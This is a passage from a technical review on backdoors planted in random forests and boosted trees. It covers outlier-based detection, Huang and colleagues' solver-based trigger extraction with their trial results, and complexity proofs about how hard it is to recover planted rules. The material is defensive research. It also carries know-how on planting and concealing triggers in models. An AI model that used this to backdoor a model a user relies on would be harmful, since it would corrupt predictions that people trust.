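General-purpose outlier detectors, which look only at feature values, can do much worse. *CatBack* reports a test of two common ones, Isolation Forest and DBSCAN, on poisoned tables. In a census-income dataset with 520 poisoned rows, Isolation Forest flagged 520 rows, all of them clean. It also missed all 9,296 poisoned rows in a forest-cover dataset. DBSCAN found 94 of the 520 poisoned census rows but also flagged 14,204 of the 25,528 clean ones, so it was more likely to flag a clean row than a poisoned one.

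These results do not contradict those of Huang and colleagues, because the attacks and detectors differed. They suggest that an input can look ordinary when judged by its feature values alone, so it may matter that Huang and colleagues' scores use the trees.

Devos and colleagues provide more direct support for looking at paths. Their score counts the trees in which an input reaches a different leaf from its nearest match among correctly classified training examples with the same predicted label:

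$$\mathrm{OC\text{-}score}(x)=\min_{x'\in D,\;M(x')=M(x)}\;\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbb{I}\big[\ell_i(x)\ne\ell_i(x')\big]$$

In this formula, ℓᵢ(*x*) is the leaf that *x* reaches in tree *i*. The formula is essentially activation similarity expressed as a distance. Devos and colleagues tested it on eight datasets with boosted trees, ordinary random forests and forests trained to resist attack. It outperformed four alternatives overall, including Isolation Forest and a score based on the model's uncertainty. The calculation is fast because a processor can compare an input with 32 training examples at a time.

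However, none of those ensembles had a backdoor. Devos and colleagues designed the score to catch adversarial examples, which are inputs changed slightly to make an honestly trained model err. They argue that such inputs exploit joint paths that never occurred in training. The housing dataset has only about 20,600 examples, so most joint paths must have gone unused, even in the eight-tree model. An unusual path is therefore a reason to distrust a prediction, but it does not show that anyone planted a rule.

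### From flagged inputs to a rule

Huang and colleagues recognise that some outliers will be innocent, which is why they add an extraction step. They collect the joint paths of the flagged inputs into a set Σ′(*M*, *y*) and ask an SMT solver for an input *x*′ that meets two conditions:

$$\|x'-x\|_0\le m\;\;\wedge\;\;\exists\,\sigma\in\Sigma'(M,y):\;x'\models\mathrm{pre}(\sigma)$$

The first condition is that *x*′ differs from some known input *x*, such as a training example, in at most *m* features. The second is that *x*′ passes every test along one of the suspicious joint paths. If the solver finds such an *x*′, the changed features and their new values are a candidate for the trigger. For a digit classifier, a candidate might set three specific pixels to 0.1, 0.7 and 0.4.

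The program repeats this for many inputs and keeps the most common change if its share of the results exceeds a chosen threshold. If no change is common enough, the program raises *m* by one and tries again. Repetition helps because a backdoor uses the same trigger each time, while ordinary outliers are likely to be unusual in different ways.

For one joint path and one training example, finding the smallest change is easy. The path's tests define a range for each feature, so a program can count the features of *x* that fall outside their ranges and move only those. The work therefore depends on the number of paths and examples to compare. Huang and colleagues prove that the query is NP-complete, but their proof allows the set to contain every joint path in the forest, whereas the trial used paths from at most 100 inputs.

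The procedure also omits a final check, in which a solver searches for a counterexample to the candidate. Without this check, the candidate remains a guess, because a change may recur often without forcing the label on every input.

### What the trial recovered

In the trial, Huang and colleagues planted one rule in each dataset's forest, once by editing and once by retraining. They then took 50 normal and 50 triggered inputs, used the path score to select suspicious joint paths, and allowed changes to at most three features. This produced 17 to 48 inputs per forest from which to extract a rule.

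| Dataset | Planted condition | Recovered after editing | Recovered after retraining | Reported rate after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iris | sepal width 2.5, petal width 0.7 | same | petal width 0.7 | 76.7% |
| Breast Cancer | mean texture 15, area error 50, worst symmetry 0.3 | same | area error 50.47 | 51.8% |
| Cod-RNA | feature 4 at 0.5, feature 7 at 0.6 | same, plus feature 0 at 0.73 | same, plus feature 0 at 0.73 | 100% |
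| MNIST | three pixels at 0.1, 0.7 and 0.4 | same | same pixels at 0.12, 0.68 and 0.43 | 100% |
| Sensorless | feature 2 at 0.7, feature 45 at 0.13 | same | feature 2 at 0.70 | 86.6% |
| Microsoft Malware | feature 2 at 2,978,096, feature 26 at 1,643,100 | same, plus feature 3 at 97,830 | feature 2 at 1,857,502, feature 3 at 97,831, feature 26 at 993,128 | 100% |

The last column appears to give the share of inputs meeting the recovered condition that received the rule's label. Huang and colleagues call this share an accuracy in their results and a probability in their discussion. After editing, it was 100% on every dataset.

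After editing, the method found every planted feature and value, but it added an unnecessary feature on two datasets. The rules planted in those datasets had two features each, which left room for an extra one under the limit of three. The planted Sensorless rule specifies class 5, while the recovered one specifies label 2. Huang and colleagues do not explain this discrepancy, which may be only a difference in numbering.

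After retraining, the method missed at least one planted feature on three of the six datasets. The rule it recovered for breast cancer had a rate of 51.8%, so the forest's predictions contradict it almost half the time. That is weak evidence in a problem with two labels, and the rule does not count as extracted by the definition used here. On the malware dataset, the recovered values for the two planted features are nearly 40% too low, yet the reported rate is 100%, so the forest seems to follow a much broader rule than the planted one.

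Huang and colleagues say the difference arises because a retrained model contains a distribution of valid rules, and their method finds a likely one. The way the rule is planted may explain this. Editing inserts tests just on either side of the planted value, which makes the trigger easy to read. Retraining lets the learning algorithm choose the thresholds, and it may put them far from the planted value or ignore one of the features.

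*Tutorials on Testing Neural Networks*, from the same research group, includes a less successful example. The data come from smartphone motion sensors, with 561 features per example. Retraining a single decision tree with 184 added examples planted a trigger on features 2, 13 and 442 in about 44 seconds. The Z3 solver then took about 115 seconds to extract 16 candidates for the trigger. Most of them combined feature 442, at roughly its planted value, with feature 52, which is not part of the trigger. Feature 13 appeared in some of them, and feature 2 did not recur. The tutorial suggests a vote among the candidates as a further step, but here a vote would pick a rule with one correct feature and one wrong one.

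### How much longer recovery took

Recovering a rule took longer than planting one on every dataset. The table compares the recovery times with the average time Huang and colleagues needed to plant one rule by the same method.

| Dataset | Recovery after editing (s) | Multiple of editing time | Recovery after retraining (s) | Multiple of retraining time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iris | 19 | 346 | 5 | 45 |
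| Breast Cancer | 507 | 909 | 439 | 288 |
| Cod-RNA | 1,637 | 33 | 1,276 | 3.3 |
| MNIST | 31,251 | 17 | 23,144 | 1.5 |
| Sensorless | 1,803 | 10 | 1,741 | 1.7 |
| Microsoft Malware | 13,378 | 27 | 12,065 | 9.4 |

Huang and colleagues present these times as consistent with their theory that embedding takes polynomial time and extraction is NP-complete. But the ratio of recovery time to editing time was largest on the two smallest datasets, where editing takes less than a second. On the other four, recovery took 10 to 33 times as long as editing, and sometimes less than twice as long as retraining. An exponential gap should widen as models grow, but the six datasets differ in too many other ways to show how the times scale.

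The absolute times are also modest: the slowest recovery took under nine hours on an ordinary PC. That would be inconvenient for someone who had to check a new model every hour, but it would hardly stop a hospital or security company with good reason to suspect a backdoor.

### What the defender already had

The trial made the defender's task much easier by including the trigger in half of the 100 inputs, so the defender had to separate two equally large groups. A user who inspects a new forest before using it would usually have no triggered inputs, so the practical method could not start. In the earlier example with one trigger per 10,000 inputs, triggered inputs make up less than 1% of those flagged, so a threshold on how often a change recurs would have to be very low for the real trigger to pass it.

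The source of the 100 samples also matters, and Huang and colleagues do not state it. A joint path through 200 deep trees tests many pixels, so a training image with only three pixels changed is unlikely to pass all of those tests unless it was already almost identical to the triggered image. If the defender also had the original of each altered image, comparing the two would have revealed the trigger without a solver.

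The path score also requires clean training data. Huang and colleagues consider this reasonable because neither of their embedding methods alters the original training set. But a defender with clean training data could replace the forest, or train a second one and examine the inputs on which the two disagree. Extraction is then mainly useful for learning what the attacker was trying to do or gathering evidence against them.

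Huang and colleagues also report no control run on a forest without a planted rule, so it is unclear how often the procedure would produce a convincing rule from such a forest. False rules are a real risk because all 50 triggered inputs share the same few altered values. Comparing them with ordinary training examples might turn up those values even if the forest had never learned to respond to them.

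The outlier results count against the claim that the planted rules are well hidden. Huang and colleagues base that claim on how hard the rules are to extract, but a user can block an attack without extracting them. A monitor could calculate the path score for each new input and decline to predict if the score is too low, as Devos and colleagues propose for adversarial examples. This would protect users during an attack if they have white-box access and can tolerate the false alarms, but it would not tell them beforehand whether the forest has a backdoor.

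### Boosted trees and numerical predictions

Huang and colleagues say that their extraction method can easily be applied to boosted trees because it works on the finished model, but they tested it only on random forests. The vote score would need to change, since boosted trees do not cast equal votes, but the path score would not. Results from Devos and colleagues suggest that the path score works well on boosted trees, at least for adversarial examples.

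Huang and colleagues are more doubtful about regression forests, which predict a number such as a price. A planted rule in such a forest would force the prediction into a narrow interval. The exact method tries the possible labels one at a time, which is impossible when the output can be any number. They therefore conjecture that no exact solution can be obtained, and they leave outlier detection for regression to future work.

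The conjecture seems too pessimistic. A finite forest has finitely many joint paths, so it has finitely many possible outputs. An SMT solver can also treat the output as an unknown number, and a MILP solver can find the highest and lowest predictions that a proposed rule allows. The continuous output therefore does not make the search impossible, though the search may well take too long for a large forest.

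### Telling a planted rule from a learned one

Even with a perfect extraction method, the user would still have to decide whether a rule is legitimate. Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) argue in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* that users cannot do this without assumptions about the data or the attack. Their examples come from image classifiers, but their argument is about training data, so it also applies to trees.

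In one experiment, they attacked a classifier by pasting hats onto some of the cat pictures in its training set. The pictures remained plausible and their unchanged labels were still correct, but adding a hat to a picture of something else then made the classifier more likely to answer "cat". They also found that adding a tennis ball to a picture could make an ordinary classifier answer "tennis ball", even though nobody had planted that trigger. An attacker could exploit either of these short rules.

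Khaddaj and colleagues conclude that every defence relies on some assumption, and point out how attackers can violate the common ones. Huang and colleagues' method relies on two of these. The first is that triggered inputs behave differently inside the model, which an attacker could try to prevent by choosing a trigger that resembles ordinary data. The second is that the trigger is small. The malware backdoor described earlier used eight features, so a search limited to three would probably miss it, and the program would have to keep raising *m*.

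As an alternative, Khaddaj and colleagues assume that the trigger is the strongest feature in the training data. They define the strength of a feature φ as

$$s_\varphi(k)=g_\varphi(k+1)-g_\varphi(k)$$

where *g*(*k*) is the model's average performance on examples with the feature when the training data contain *k* other such examples. A feature is strong if one more example makes a large difference. Their justification is that if some natural feature were stronger, it would make a better trigger, and a defence would have no reason to single out the planted one. To illustrate the measure, they trained 100,000 models on random halves of an image dataset in which 1% of the pictures had a small red square and a false label.

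This approach looks for suspicious training examples, and an edited forest has none. For an edited forest, the user can only compare the recovered rule with outside knowledge or with a forest trained on clean data. Both comparisons can be inconclusive, as they are for the Iris rule. In the standard dataset, no setosa has a petal wider than 0.6 cm and no versicolor has one narrower than 1.0 cm. The planted value of 0.7 cm lies in this gap, where the dataset has no examples but a forest must still assign a label. A forest trained on clean data might label it setosa or versicolor, depending on where the learning algorithm put the thresholds.

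## Proofs that recovery is hard in the worst case

Huang and colleagues argue that planted rules are well hidden because planting one takes polynomial time, whereas their extraction query is NP-complete. How much this protects an attacker depends on what the user is trying to find out about the forest. The user might ask:

- Is there an input that receives label *y*, or one that does so within *m* feature changes of a known input?
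- Does a given rule hold for every input?
- Is there any rule with at most *k* conditions that forces label *y*?

These questions belong to three complexity classes. A user who suspects a backdoor but has never seen a trigger has to search for an unknown rule, the hardest of these tasks. Huang and colleagues' theorem is about finding an input.

### Finding an input with a given label

Kantchelian and colleagues proved their NP-completeness result by translating 3-SAT formulas into trees. A 3-SAT formula is a list of clauses, each joining three variables or negated variables with "or", and the task is to make every clause true at once. Each variable becomes a feature, and each clause becomes a tree that tests the clause's three variables in turn. The leaf on the one path where the clause is false holds minus the total number of clauses, and all other leaves hold +1.

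For example, the formula

$$(p \lor q \lor r)\land(\lnot p\lor q\lor s)\land(\lnot q\lor\lnot r\lor\lnot s)$$

has three clauses, so it becomes three trees with a penalty of −3. Four of the 16 possible inputs show how the scores work:

| *p* | *q* | *r* | *s* | Tree 1 | Tree 2 | Tree 3 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −3 | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | −3 | 1 | −1 |
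| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | −3 | −1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |

An input that makes every clause true scores 3. An input that makes a clause false loses 3 in that tree and gains at most 2 from the others, so its score is negative. The ensemble therefore gives some input a positive score exactly when the formula has a solution. A penalty of −1 instead of −3 would be too small, because the input in the first row would then score 1 even though it makes a clause false.

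The translation takes time proportional to the length of the formula, so a polynomial-time algorithm that found positive scores in every ensemble would also solve 3-SAT, and therefore every problem in NP, in polynomial time.

In a random forest that decides by vote, no leaf can hold −3, so Huang and colleagues get the same effect by adding trees. For a formula with *n* clauses, they use *n* trees that each vote "true" when their clause is true, and *n* − 1 trees that always vote "false". The example becomes a forest of five trees, where "true" needs three votes. Two trees always vote "false", so all three clause trees have to vote "true".

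Ordyniak, Paesani and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining Decisions in ML Models*, proved that the problem stays NP-hard for voting forests even when no tree has more than two tests. They start from the clique problem, which asks whether a network contains *k* points that are all connected to one another. Each of the network's *n* points becomes a feature, and an input selects the points whose features are 1. For every unconnected pair, the forest has *n* identical trees that vote for label 1 unless the input selects both points. For every point, the forest has one tree that votes for label 1 if the input selects that point.

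If an unconnected pair is selected, label 1 loses at least *n* votes, and the single-point trees can at best make up that loss. Ordyniak and colleagues then add enough trees that always vote for 0 so that label 1 wins only if at least *k* points are selected and every pair of them is connected. A tree with two tests is easy to read, so the difficulty comes entirely from combining the trees.

The problem is still NP-complete for ensembles when the search starts from a known input and only a limited number of features may change, as Bassan, Amir and colleagues (2025) report in *What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?*. For one tree, it takes polynomial time. A program visits each leaf that has the wanted label, counts the features of the input that fail the tests on the way there, and picks the leaf with the lowest count. In the earlier Iris tree, a flower with a petal length of 4 and a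 petal width of 1.0 is labeled versicolor, and changing only the petal length would make the label setosa. In an ensemble, the same procedure would have to visit joint paths instead of leaves.

### Checking a given rule

A program can check a rule in one tree by removing every branch that contradicts the rule's conditions. The rule holds if every remaining leaf has the rule's label. Huang and colleagues' embedding algorithms do essentially this when searching for unlearned paths.

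In an ensemble, a program can cut off the same branches, but it must then determine whether the pruned trees can ever together give another label. In *Trading Complexity for Sparsity in Random Forest Explanations*, Audemard, Bellart and colleagues (2021) proved that checking a rule in a random forest is coNP-complete.

The rule itself does not have to be complicated. Even a rule with no conditions, "every input gets label 1", can be hard to check. A construction that Izza and Marques-Silva (2021) use in *On Explaining Random Forests with SAT* shows why. It starts from a formula in disjunctive normal form (DNF), which is a list of terms joined by "or", where each term joins variables or negated variables with "and". A short example is

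$$(p\land q)\lor\lnot p\lor\lnot q$$

Each of the *n* terms becomes a tree that votes for label 1 when the term is true, and *n* − 1 further trees always vote for 1. The formula here has three terms, so the forest has five trees. Label 1 gets at least three votes, a majority, if any term is true, and only two otherwise. The forest therefore gives every input label 1 exactly when the formula is true for all values of its variables. This formula is always true, because either *p* and *q* are both true or at least one of them is false. Deciding whether a DNF formula is always true is coNP-complete in general.

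Audemard and colleagues also proved that the reverse translation, from a forest to a DNF formula, can require a formula whose size is more than polynomial in the size of the forest. A single tree translates into a DNF formula of about the same size, so a user cannot in general avoid the problem by rewriting a forest as one tree of manageable size.

Planted rules can be much easier to check than worst-case rules. Editing makes more than half of the trees obey the rule individually, and so does retraining if it removes every unlearned path from that many trees. Someone who knows the rule can therefore check each tree separately, and if more than half obey it, the forest must too. Audemard and colleagues call a set of an input's feature values a "majoritary reason" if it passes this test and would fail it if any one value were dropped.

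But some valid rules fail the test. Suppose one tree outputs the value of *c*, another outputs the opposite of *c*, and a third outputs *a*. When *a* is 1, the third tree and exactly one of the others vote for 1, so the rule "*a* implies 1" holds for the forest. The third tree is the only individual tree for which it holds. The hard cases are rules like this one, where different trees make up the majority for different inputs.

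A user might also settle for knowing how often a rule holds, meaning the share of inputs satisfying its condition that get its label. Bassan and colleagues show that, when features are 0 or 1, calculating this share exactly is #P-complete for ensembles but takes polynomial time for a single tree. #P is a class of counting problems, and theorists believe its hardest members are harder than anything in NP. Estimating the share takes much less computation. With 10,000 random inputs that satisfy the condition, the user can usually get within about one percentage point, but would probably miss an exception that affects one input in a million.

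### Searching for an unknown rule

Researchers study two versions of the search for a short rule, and both are exists-forall questions.

In the version that starts from a particular input, the user looks for at most *k* of its feature values that force its label, which is a sufficient reason with at most *k* features. The other version has no starting input, so the user may choose any values. Ordyniak and colleagues call a solution to this version a global abductive explanation, defined as a set of values for some of the features such that every input with those values receives a given label. When the features are 0 or 1, this is exactly the definition of a trigger rule. With numerical features, the only difference is that a trigger rule gives each chosen feature a range rather than a single value.

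Even for one tree, finding the shortest sufficient reason is NP-complete. The versicolor flower in the Iris example shows why. Suppose its sepal width is 2.5. To guarantee the label, the user must fix enough features to rule out every leaf with a different label. Only petal length rules out the setosa leaf, and only petal width rules out one of the virginica leaves, so the user must fix both. In a larger tree, any one of several features may rule out a given wrong leaf, and the user needs the smallest set of features that rules out every wrong leaf. This is the hitting set problem, which is NP-complete.

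For one tree, the version without a starting input is in NP, because checking a proposed rule takes polynomial time. Ordyniak and colleagues could not establish whether it is NP-complete, but they proved that it has no polynomial-time algorithm unless two classes called FPT and W[1] are equal. FPT contains problems that an algorithm can solve in polynomial time apart from a factor that depends only on a chosen number, here *k*. W[1] contains these problems and also the clique problem, and theorists believe that the two classes differ. The proof turns a clique problem into a tree whose size grows exponentially with *k*, so it does not show NP-hardness.

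For ensembles, Ordyniak and colleagues proved that the search is coNP-hard even when *k* is zero, because the empty rule holds only when the model gives every input the same label. This leaves open whether larger values of *k* make the problem harder.

Bassan and colleagues state the stronger result that deciding whether a sufficient reason with at most *k* features exists is complete for the second level of the polynomial hierarchy. Audemard and colleagues had claimed this earlier, but Bassan and colleagues found a gap in their proof. The earlier proof started from the problem of finding the smallest contradictory subset of a list of clauses that cannot all be true. It gave each clause a switch feature, and fixing that feature at 1 was meant to select the clause. The gap is that a sufficient reason can also fix the variables inside the clauses.

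For example, the clauses ¬*p*, *p* ∨ *q* and ¬*q* contradict one another only if all three are present. But once *p* is fixed at 1, ¬*p* is false by itself. A sufficient reason then needs only two features, *p* and one switch, although the smallest contradictory list has three clauses.

Bassan and colleagues' own proof rewrites a DNF formula so that it contains only the variables of one chosen term, but this step seems to fail as well. Suppose the chosen term is a single variable *z* that occurs nowhere else. The rewritten formula would contain only *z*, so it would be easy to check whether it is always true. The answer would be the same for the original formula, but deciding whether a DNF formula is always true is coNP-complete even with at most three variables per term. So no polynomial-time rewriting of this kind exists unless P = NP.

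The result is still correct, and a more direct construction proves it for both versions of the search. The construction starts from a statement of the form "there are values of *x*₁, …, *x*ₙ such that, for all values of the *y* variables, the DNF formula φ is true". Deciding whether such statements are true is a standard complete problem for the second level.

Each *x*ᵢ becomes two features, *u*ᵢ for "*x*ᵢ is true" and *v*ᵢ for "*x*ᵢ is false". If φ has *T* terms, the ensemble has one tree per term, which adds 1 when the term is true and 0 otherwise. It also has one tree per pair, which subtracts *T* when *u*ᵢ and *v*ᵢ are both 0 and adds nothing otherwise. The total score is positive exactly when every pair contains a 1 and at least one term is true.

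A rule with at most *n* conditions that guarantees a positive score has to set one feature to 1 in each of the *n* pairs. This uses all its conditions and chooses a value for each *x*ᵢ. The *y* features and the other feature in each pair remain free, but changing that other feature from 0 to 1 can only make more terms true. The rule therefore holds exactly when φ, with those *x* values, is true for all values of the *y* variables.

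For instance, the statement "there is an *x* such that, for all *y*, (*x* and *y*) or (*x* and not *y*) is true" produces an ensemble whose only one-condition rule for label 1 is *u* = 1, which corresponds to making *x* true.

The same ensemble also works in the proof for sufficient reasons if the starting input has a 1 in every *u* and *v*. If that input does not get a positive score, the original statement is false. Repeating some trees and adding constant trees turns the scores into equal votes, so the result also applies to random forests.

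Knowing which features form the trigger does not make the worst case easier. Izza and Marques-Silva's construction can represent φ directly as a forest, with the *x* variables as the trigger features and the *y* variables as the other features. Finding the trigger's values is then the same second-level problem. This matches Wurm's result for neural networks with a patch in a known position.

A user can still search for a rule with a SAT solver. In each round, the solver finds a candidate rule that meets the current constraints, then searches for an input that breaks it. The user adds that input to the constraints for the next round. Each check takes a single query, but the number of rounds can grow exponentially in the worst case.

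Finding a rule from which no condition can be dropped is easier, though a shorter rule may exist. The user starts with all the values of a known input, frees one feature at a time, and fixes it again if the solver finds that the label can now change. For a 784-pixel image, this takes at most 784 checks. Izza and Marques-Silva proved that deciding whether a proposed set of values is minimal in this sense is complete for a class called D^P. Each question in this class combines a part in coNP, here whether the values force the label, with a part in NP, here whether each value is needed.

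The table compares the results for one tree with those for an ensemble:

| Question | One tree | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|
| Does any input receive label *y*? | polynomial | NP-complete |
| Can at most *m* changes to a known input alter its label? | polynomial | NP-complete |
| Does a given rule hold for every input? | polynomial | coNP-complete |
| For what share of matching inputs does the rule hold? | polynomial | #P-complete |
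| Do at most *k* values of a known input force its label? | NP-complete | complete for the second level |
| Does any rule with at most *k* conditions force label *y*? | in NP; no polynomial algorithm unless FPT = W[1] | complete for the second level |

### The theorem about extraction

Huang and colleagues prove that it is NP-complete to decide whether changing at most *m* features of a known sample can make it follow a suspicious joint path, which is the query in their practical method. For the proof, they build the forest of 2*n* − 1 trees from a 3-SAT formula, treat all of the forest's joint paths as potentially suspicious, and set *m* to the number of variables.

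With these choices, neither restriction in the query has any effect, because two inputs cannot differ in more features than they have, and every input labelled "true" follows one of the suspicious paths that end in "true". The query is then equivalent to asking whether any input receives the label "true", which Kantchelian and colleagues had already studied. Huang and colleagues say that extraction has stronger constraints than this. That is correct for the general query, but their proof does not use those constraints.

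A more serious problem is the size of the set of paths. Each clause tree has three leaves labeled "true", so *n* clauses allow up to 3^*n* combinations of leaves that make the forest output "true". The three-clause example has at most 27, but a formula with 100 clauses has up to about 5 × 10^47. Conflicts between tests rule out some of these, but exponentially many can remain. A reduction that has to write them all down does not run in polynomial time, so it does not prove that the query is NP-hard when the input lists the paths explicitly.

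Given an explicit list of paths, the query is easy, because a program only has to count how many of a sample's features fall outside each path's ranges. Doing this for every path and sample takes time proportional to the number of paths times the number of samples times the number of features.

In the trial, extraction started from at most 48 flagged inputs per forest, and so from at most 48 joint paths. For MNIST, comparing 48 paths with all 60,000 training images would take about 2.3 billion comparisons of a pixel with a range, which an ordinary PC can do in minutes or less. Recovery from the edited MNIST forest took 31,251 seconds (about 8.7 hours), so NP-completeness does not explain the long running time. A more likely cause is that the trial used a general-purpose solver for a simple counting task.

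The theorem also describes *m* as fixed, but in the proof it grows with the number of variables. If *m* is constant and the features are 0 or 1, a program can try every possible change in polynomial time by running the model on each result. Ordyniak and colleagues prove this for any model that makes predictions in polynomial time. For example, with 784 black-or-white pixels, there are about 80 million ways to choose three to change.

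The theorem is correct if the forest itself describes the paths and *m* is part of the problem instance. Deciding whether a limited change can produce label *y* is then NP-complete. Planting a rule takes polynomial time, so if P ≠ NP, planting a rule is easier in the worst case than finding an input with label *y*. But finding one such input does not recover a rule.

If extraction means finding an unknown short rule that the forest is guaranteed to obey, the gap is wider than Huang and colleagues claim, because this search problem is complete for the second level of the polynomial hierarchy. This result applies only to algorithms that must work for every forest, so forests with planted rules may be much easier.

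### Why an edited forest may be easy

Anyone who has one triggered input may be able to recover an edited rule quickly with a simple algorithm that Audemard and colleagues describe for finding a majoritary reason. The algorithm starts with all of the input's feature values fixed and goes through the features one at a time, freeing a feature only if more than half of the trees, checked separately, still guarantee the label. If every feature is 0 or 1, the running time is at most proportional to the number of features times the size of the forest.

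Suppose an attacker has edited 101 of 200 trees to plant a rule with three features, and about 34 of the edited trees rely on each feature. The algorithm can free any feature outside the trigger while the trigger features stay fixed, because the 101 edited trees still guarantee the attacker's label. Freeing a trigger feature allows about 34 trees to return to their original votes, which leaves about 67 edited trees voting for the attacker's label, plus any others that already did. If the original forest voted clearly for a different label on this input, the total will be below 101, and the algorithm has to keep the feature. It would then finish with exactly the three planted features.

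The same approach works with numerical features if the program fixes each remaining feature at its value in the input. It would find the trigger's features and a working value for each, and further checks could widen these values into ranges.

An attacker could try to prevent this by editing all 200 trees. Freeing one of the three trigger features might then leave about 133 trees that guarantee the label, so the algorithm could drop that feature. But the resulting shorter rule would also hold for the forest, so the user would still have found a working trigger.

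Audemard and colleagues proved that finding the shortest majoritary reason is NP-complete in general. The closest true statement to Huang and colleagues' claim is probably that editing takes polynomial time, while the shortest rule that most trees individually obey can be hard to find, even from a triggered input. In the example, though, the simple algorithm could find the attacker's rule without solving the general problem. A user without a triggered input would have to start from a clean one, which would probably produce an ordinary rule.

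### Worst cases and trained models

These hardness proofs all build forests from formulas or networks. Such forests may not resemble one that a hospital trained on patient records, or one that an attacker edited to add a backdoor, so the proofs do not show how hard any particular trained model is to analyse.

Kantchelian and colleagues note that, despite their hardness theorem, ensembles produced by common learning algorithms may be easy to evade in practice. Izza and Marques-Silva's SAT-based method usually found a minimal sufficient reason in a fraction of a second for forests of realistic size, even though deciding whether a set of values is such a reason is D^P-complete. Proofs that forging a watermark is NP-hard likewise leave open whether forging one is hard in practice.

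To protect a backdoor, an attacker would need a method for producing forests that are accurate on ordinary data and whose hidden rule is almost always hard to recover. None of these worst-case proofs provides such a method.

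## Proofs that recovery becomes easier under restrictions

The hardness proofs allow any number of trees, trees of any size and rules of any length. A real ensemble may have only a few trees, or a user may worry only about triggers with two or three features. Parameterized complexity is the study of what happens when one such quantity, called the parameter *k*, stays small while the rest of the input grows. It separates two kinds of running time:

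$$f(k)\cdot n^{c}\qquad\text{and}\qquad n^{k}$$

Here *n* is the size of the input, *c* is a constant, and *f* can be any function of *k*. Both running times are polynomial in *n* once *k* is fixed, but they can differ greatly. If *n* is 1,000 and *k* is 10, then 2^*k* × *n*² is about a billion steps, while *n*^*k* is 10^30.

The class FPT consists of problems that have algorithms of the first kind. A W[1]-hard problem is at least as hard as the clique problem described earlier, and every known algorithm for the clique problem has *k* in the exponent of *n*. Theorists therefore believe that W[1]-hard problems have no algorithm of the first kind. The Exponential Time Hypothesis also implies this, but OpenAI's 3-SAT algorithm refuted that hypothesis. The refutation is not known to imply that FPT equals W[1].

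### Few trees

Ordyniak and colleagues handle a small ensemble by merging its trees into one. Their algorithm attaches a copy of the second tree to every leaf of the first, then a copy of the third tree to every leaf of the result, and so on. Each leaf of the merged tree corresponds to one path through each original tree and takes the label that most of those paths lead to. With *k* trees of at most *m* leaves each, the merged tree has at most *m*^*k* leaves.

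Any problem solvable in polynomial time for one tree is also solvable in polynomial time for a fixed number of trees. This includes checking a given rule and finding the smallest change that alters a label. Finding a short rule also becomes easier, but remains as hard as it is for one tree. Its complexity falls from the second level of the polynomial hierarchy to NP, so a single query to a SAT solver can settle it.

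The number of joint paths still grows exponentially with the number of trees. Five trees with 30 leaves each have at most 24.3 million joint paths, which a laptop can list, but ten such trees have up to about 6 × 10^14. A better algorithm probably cannot avoid this growth, because Bassan and colleagues show that checking a rule, parameterized by the number of trees, is as hard as the clique problem.

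Ordyniak and colleagues prove the hardness half of that result using the problem of choosing one point from each of *k* groups in a network so that every two chosen points are connected. For every pair of groups, they build a tree that votes "yes" only if the input selects exactly one point from each group and the two points are connected. They then add trees that always vote "no", one fewer than the number of pair trees, so the forest outputs "yes" only if every pair tree votes "yes". For five groups, this takes ten pair trees and nine that always vote "no". The number of trees depends only on *k*, though the pair trees get larger as the network grows.

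A limit on the number of features also helps. *Robustness Verification of Tree-based Models* (2019) connects two leaves from different trees if their boxes overlap. When every pair in a set of boxes overlaps, all the boxes share a common point, so a feasible joint path is a set of mutually connected leaves, one from each tree. For *K* trees with at most *n* leaves and *d* features, exact verification takes at most on the order of

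$$\min\{\,n^{K},\;(2Kn)^{d}\,\}$$

steps. With a fixed number of features, the second bound is polynomial however many trees there are.

Bassan and colleagues advise practitioners who want explainable models to use a few deep trees instead of many shallow ones. Five trees with 256 leaves each and 160 trees with 8 leaves each both have 1,280 leaves in total, but the five deep trees have at most about 10^12 joint paths, while the shallow ones have up to 3 × 10^144. This advice addresses only the computation needed for analysis. Ensembles are usually accurate because they have many trees, and Bassan and colleagues do not measure how much accuracy a model would lose with only five.

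### Small trees

Limiting the size of each tree does not make recovery easier in the worst case. The 3-SAT and clique constructions described earlier need at most three tests per tree, and a longer formula or a larger network adds trees without making any of them bigger.

Bassan and colleagues prove that all the explanation problems they study remain just as hard when the trees have constant size. For the unknown-rule search, this follows from the construction given earlier. If every term in the formula has at most three variables, each tree needs at most three tests, and deciding whether such a formula has a solution is still complete for the second level of the polynomial hierarchy.

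A depth limit, which most tree-learning programs offer, therefore gives a user no guarantee unless the number of trees is also limited. Ordyniak and colleagues prove that if both numbers are parameters, even finding the shortest unknown rule is in FPT. Their proof translates the forest into a circuit and applies a general theorem about logic on circuits. The function *f* in that theorem can be extremely large, so a user would need a different algorithm in practice.

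### Short triggers

A user with one clean image can try every change of at most *k* features to see whether any gives the image label *y*. This takes polynomial time for fixed *k*, but it can still take far too long.

For example, suppose the image has 784 pixels, the trigger has three, and the thresholds in the forest divide each pixel's brightness into 50 intervals. One value from each interval is enough, because the forest treats all values in an interval alike. The number of altered images to try is

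$$\binom{784}{3}\times 50^{3}\approx 8.0\times10^{7}\times1.25\times10^{5}\approx10^{13}$$

A computer making a million predictions per second would need about 116 days, and about 3,100 years for a four-pixel trigger. Ordyniak and colleagues prove that this search is W[1]-hard even when every tree has constant size, so probably no general method can remove *k* from the exponent.

The search also finds changes that work only on this image. The user can discard most of these by making the same change to other images, which adds little work if few candidates remain after the first round. To prove that a remaining candidate always works, the user still has to check a rule. Checking a rule is coNP-complete however short the rule is, because the features outside it can take any value.

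Fixing the length does make the overall search easier, though. With black-or-white pixels, there are about 640 million possible rules with exactly three conditions, and this number grows only polynomially with the number of pixels. If none of these rules forces label *y*, one counterexample per rule proves it. The search for an unknown rule of fixed length is therefore in coNP, instead of being complete for the second level. In principle, a user could run a solver once per candidate and avoid the exponential number of rounds that the general search may need.

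### Trees with one split

Ensembles become much easier to analyse when every tree makes only one test. Wang, Zhang and others studied these one-split trees, called decision stumps, in boosted ensembles. As Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *On ℓp-norm Robustness of Ensemble Decision Stumps and Trees*, point out, all the trees that test the same feature can be added together, so the score is a sum with one term for each feature:

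$$F(x)=\sum_{j=1}^{d} g_j(x_j)$$

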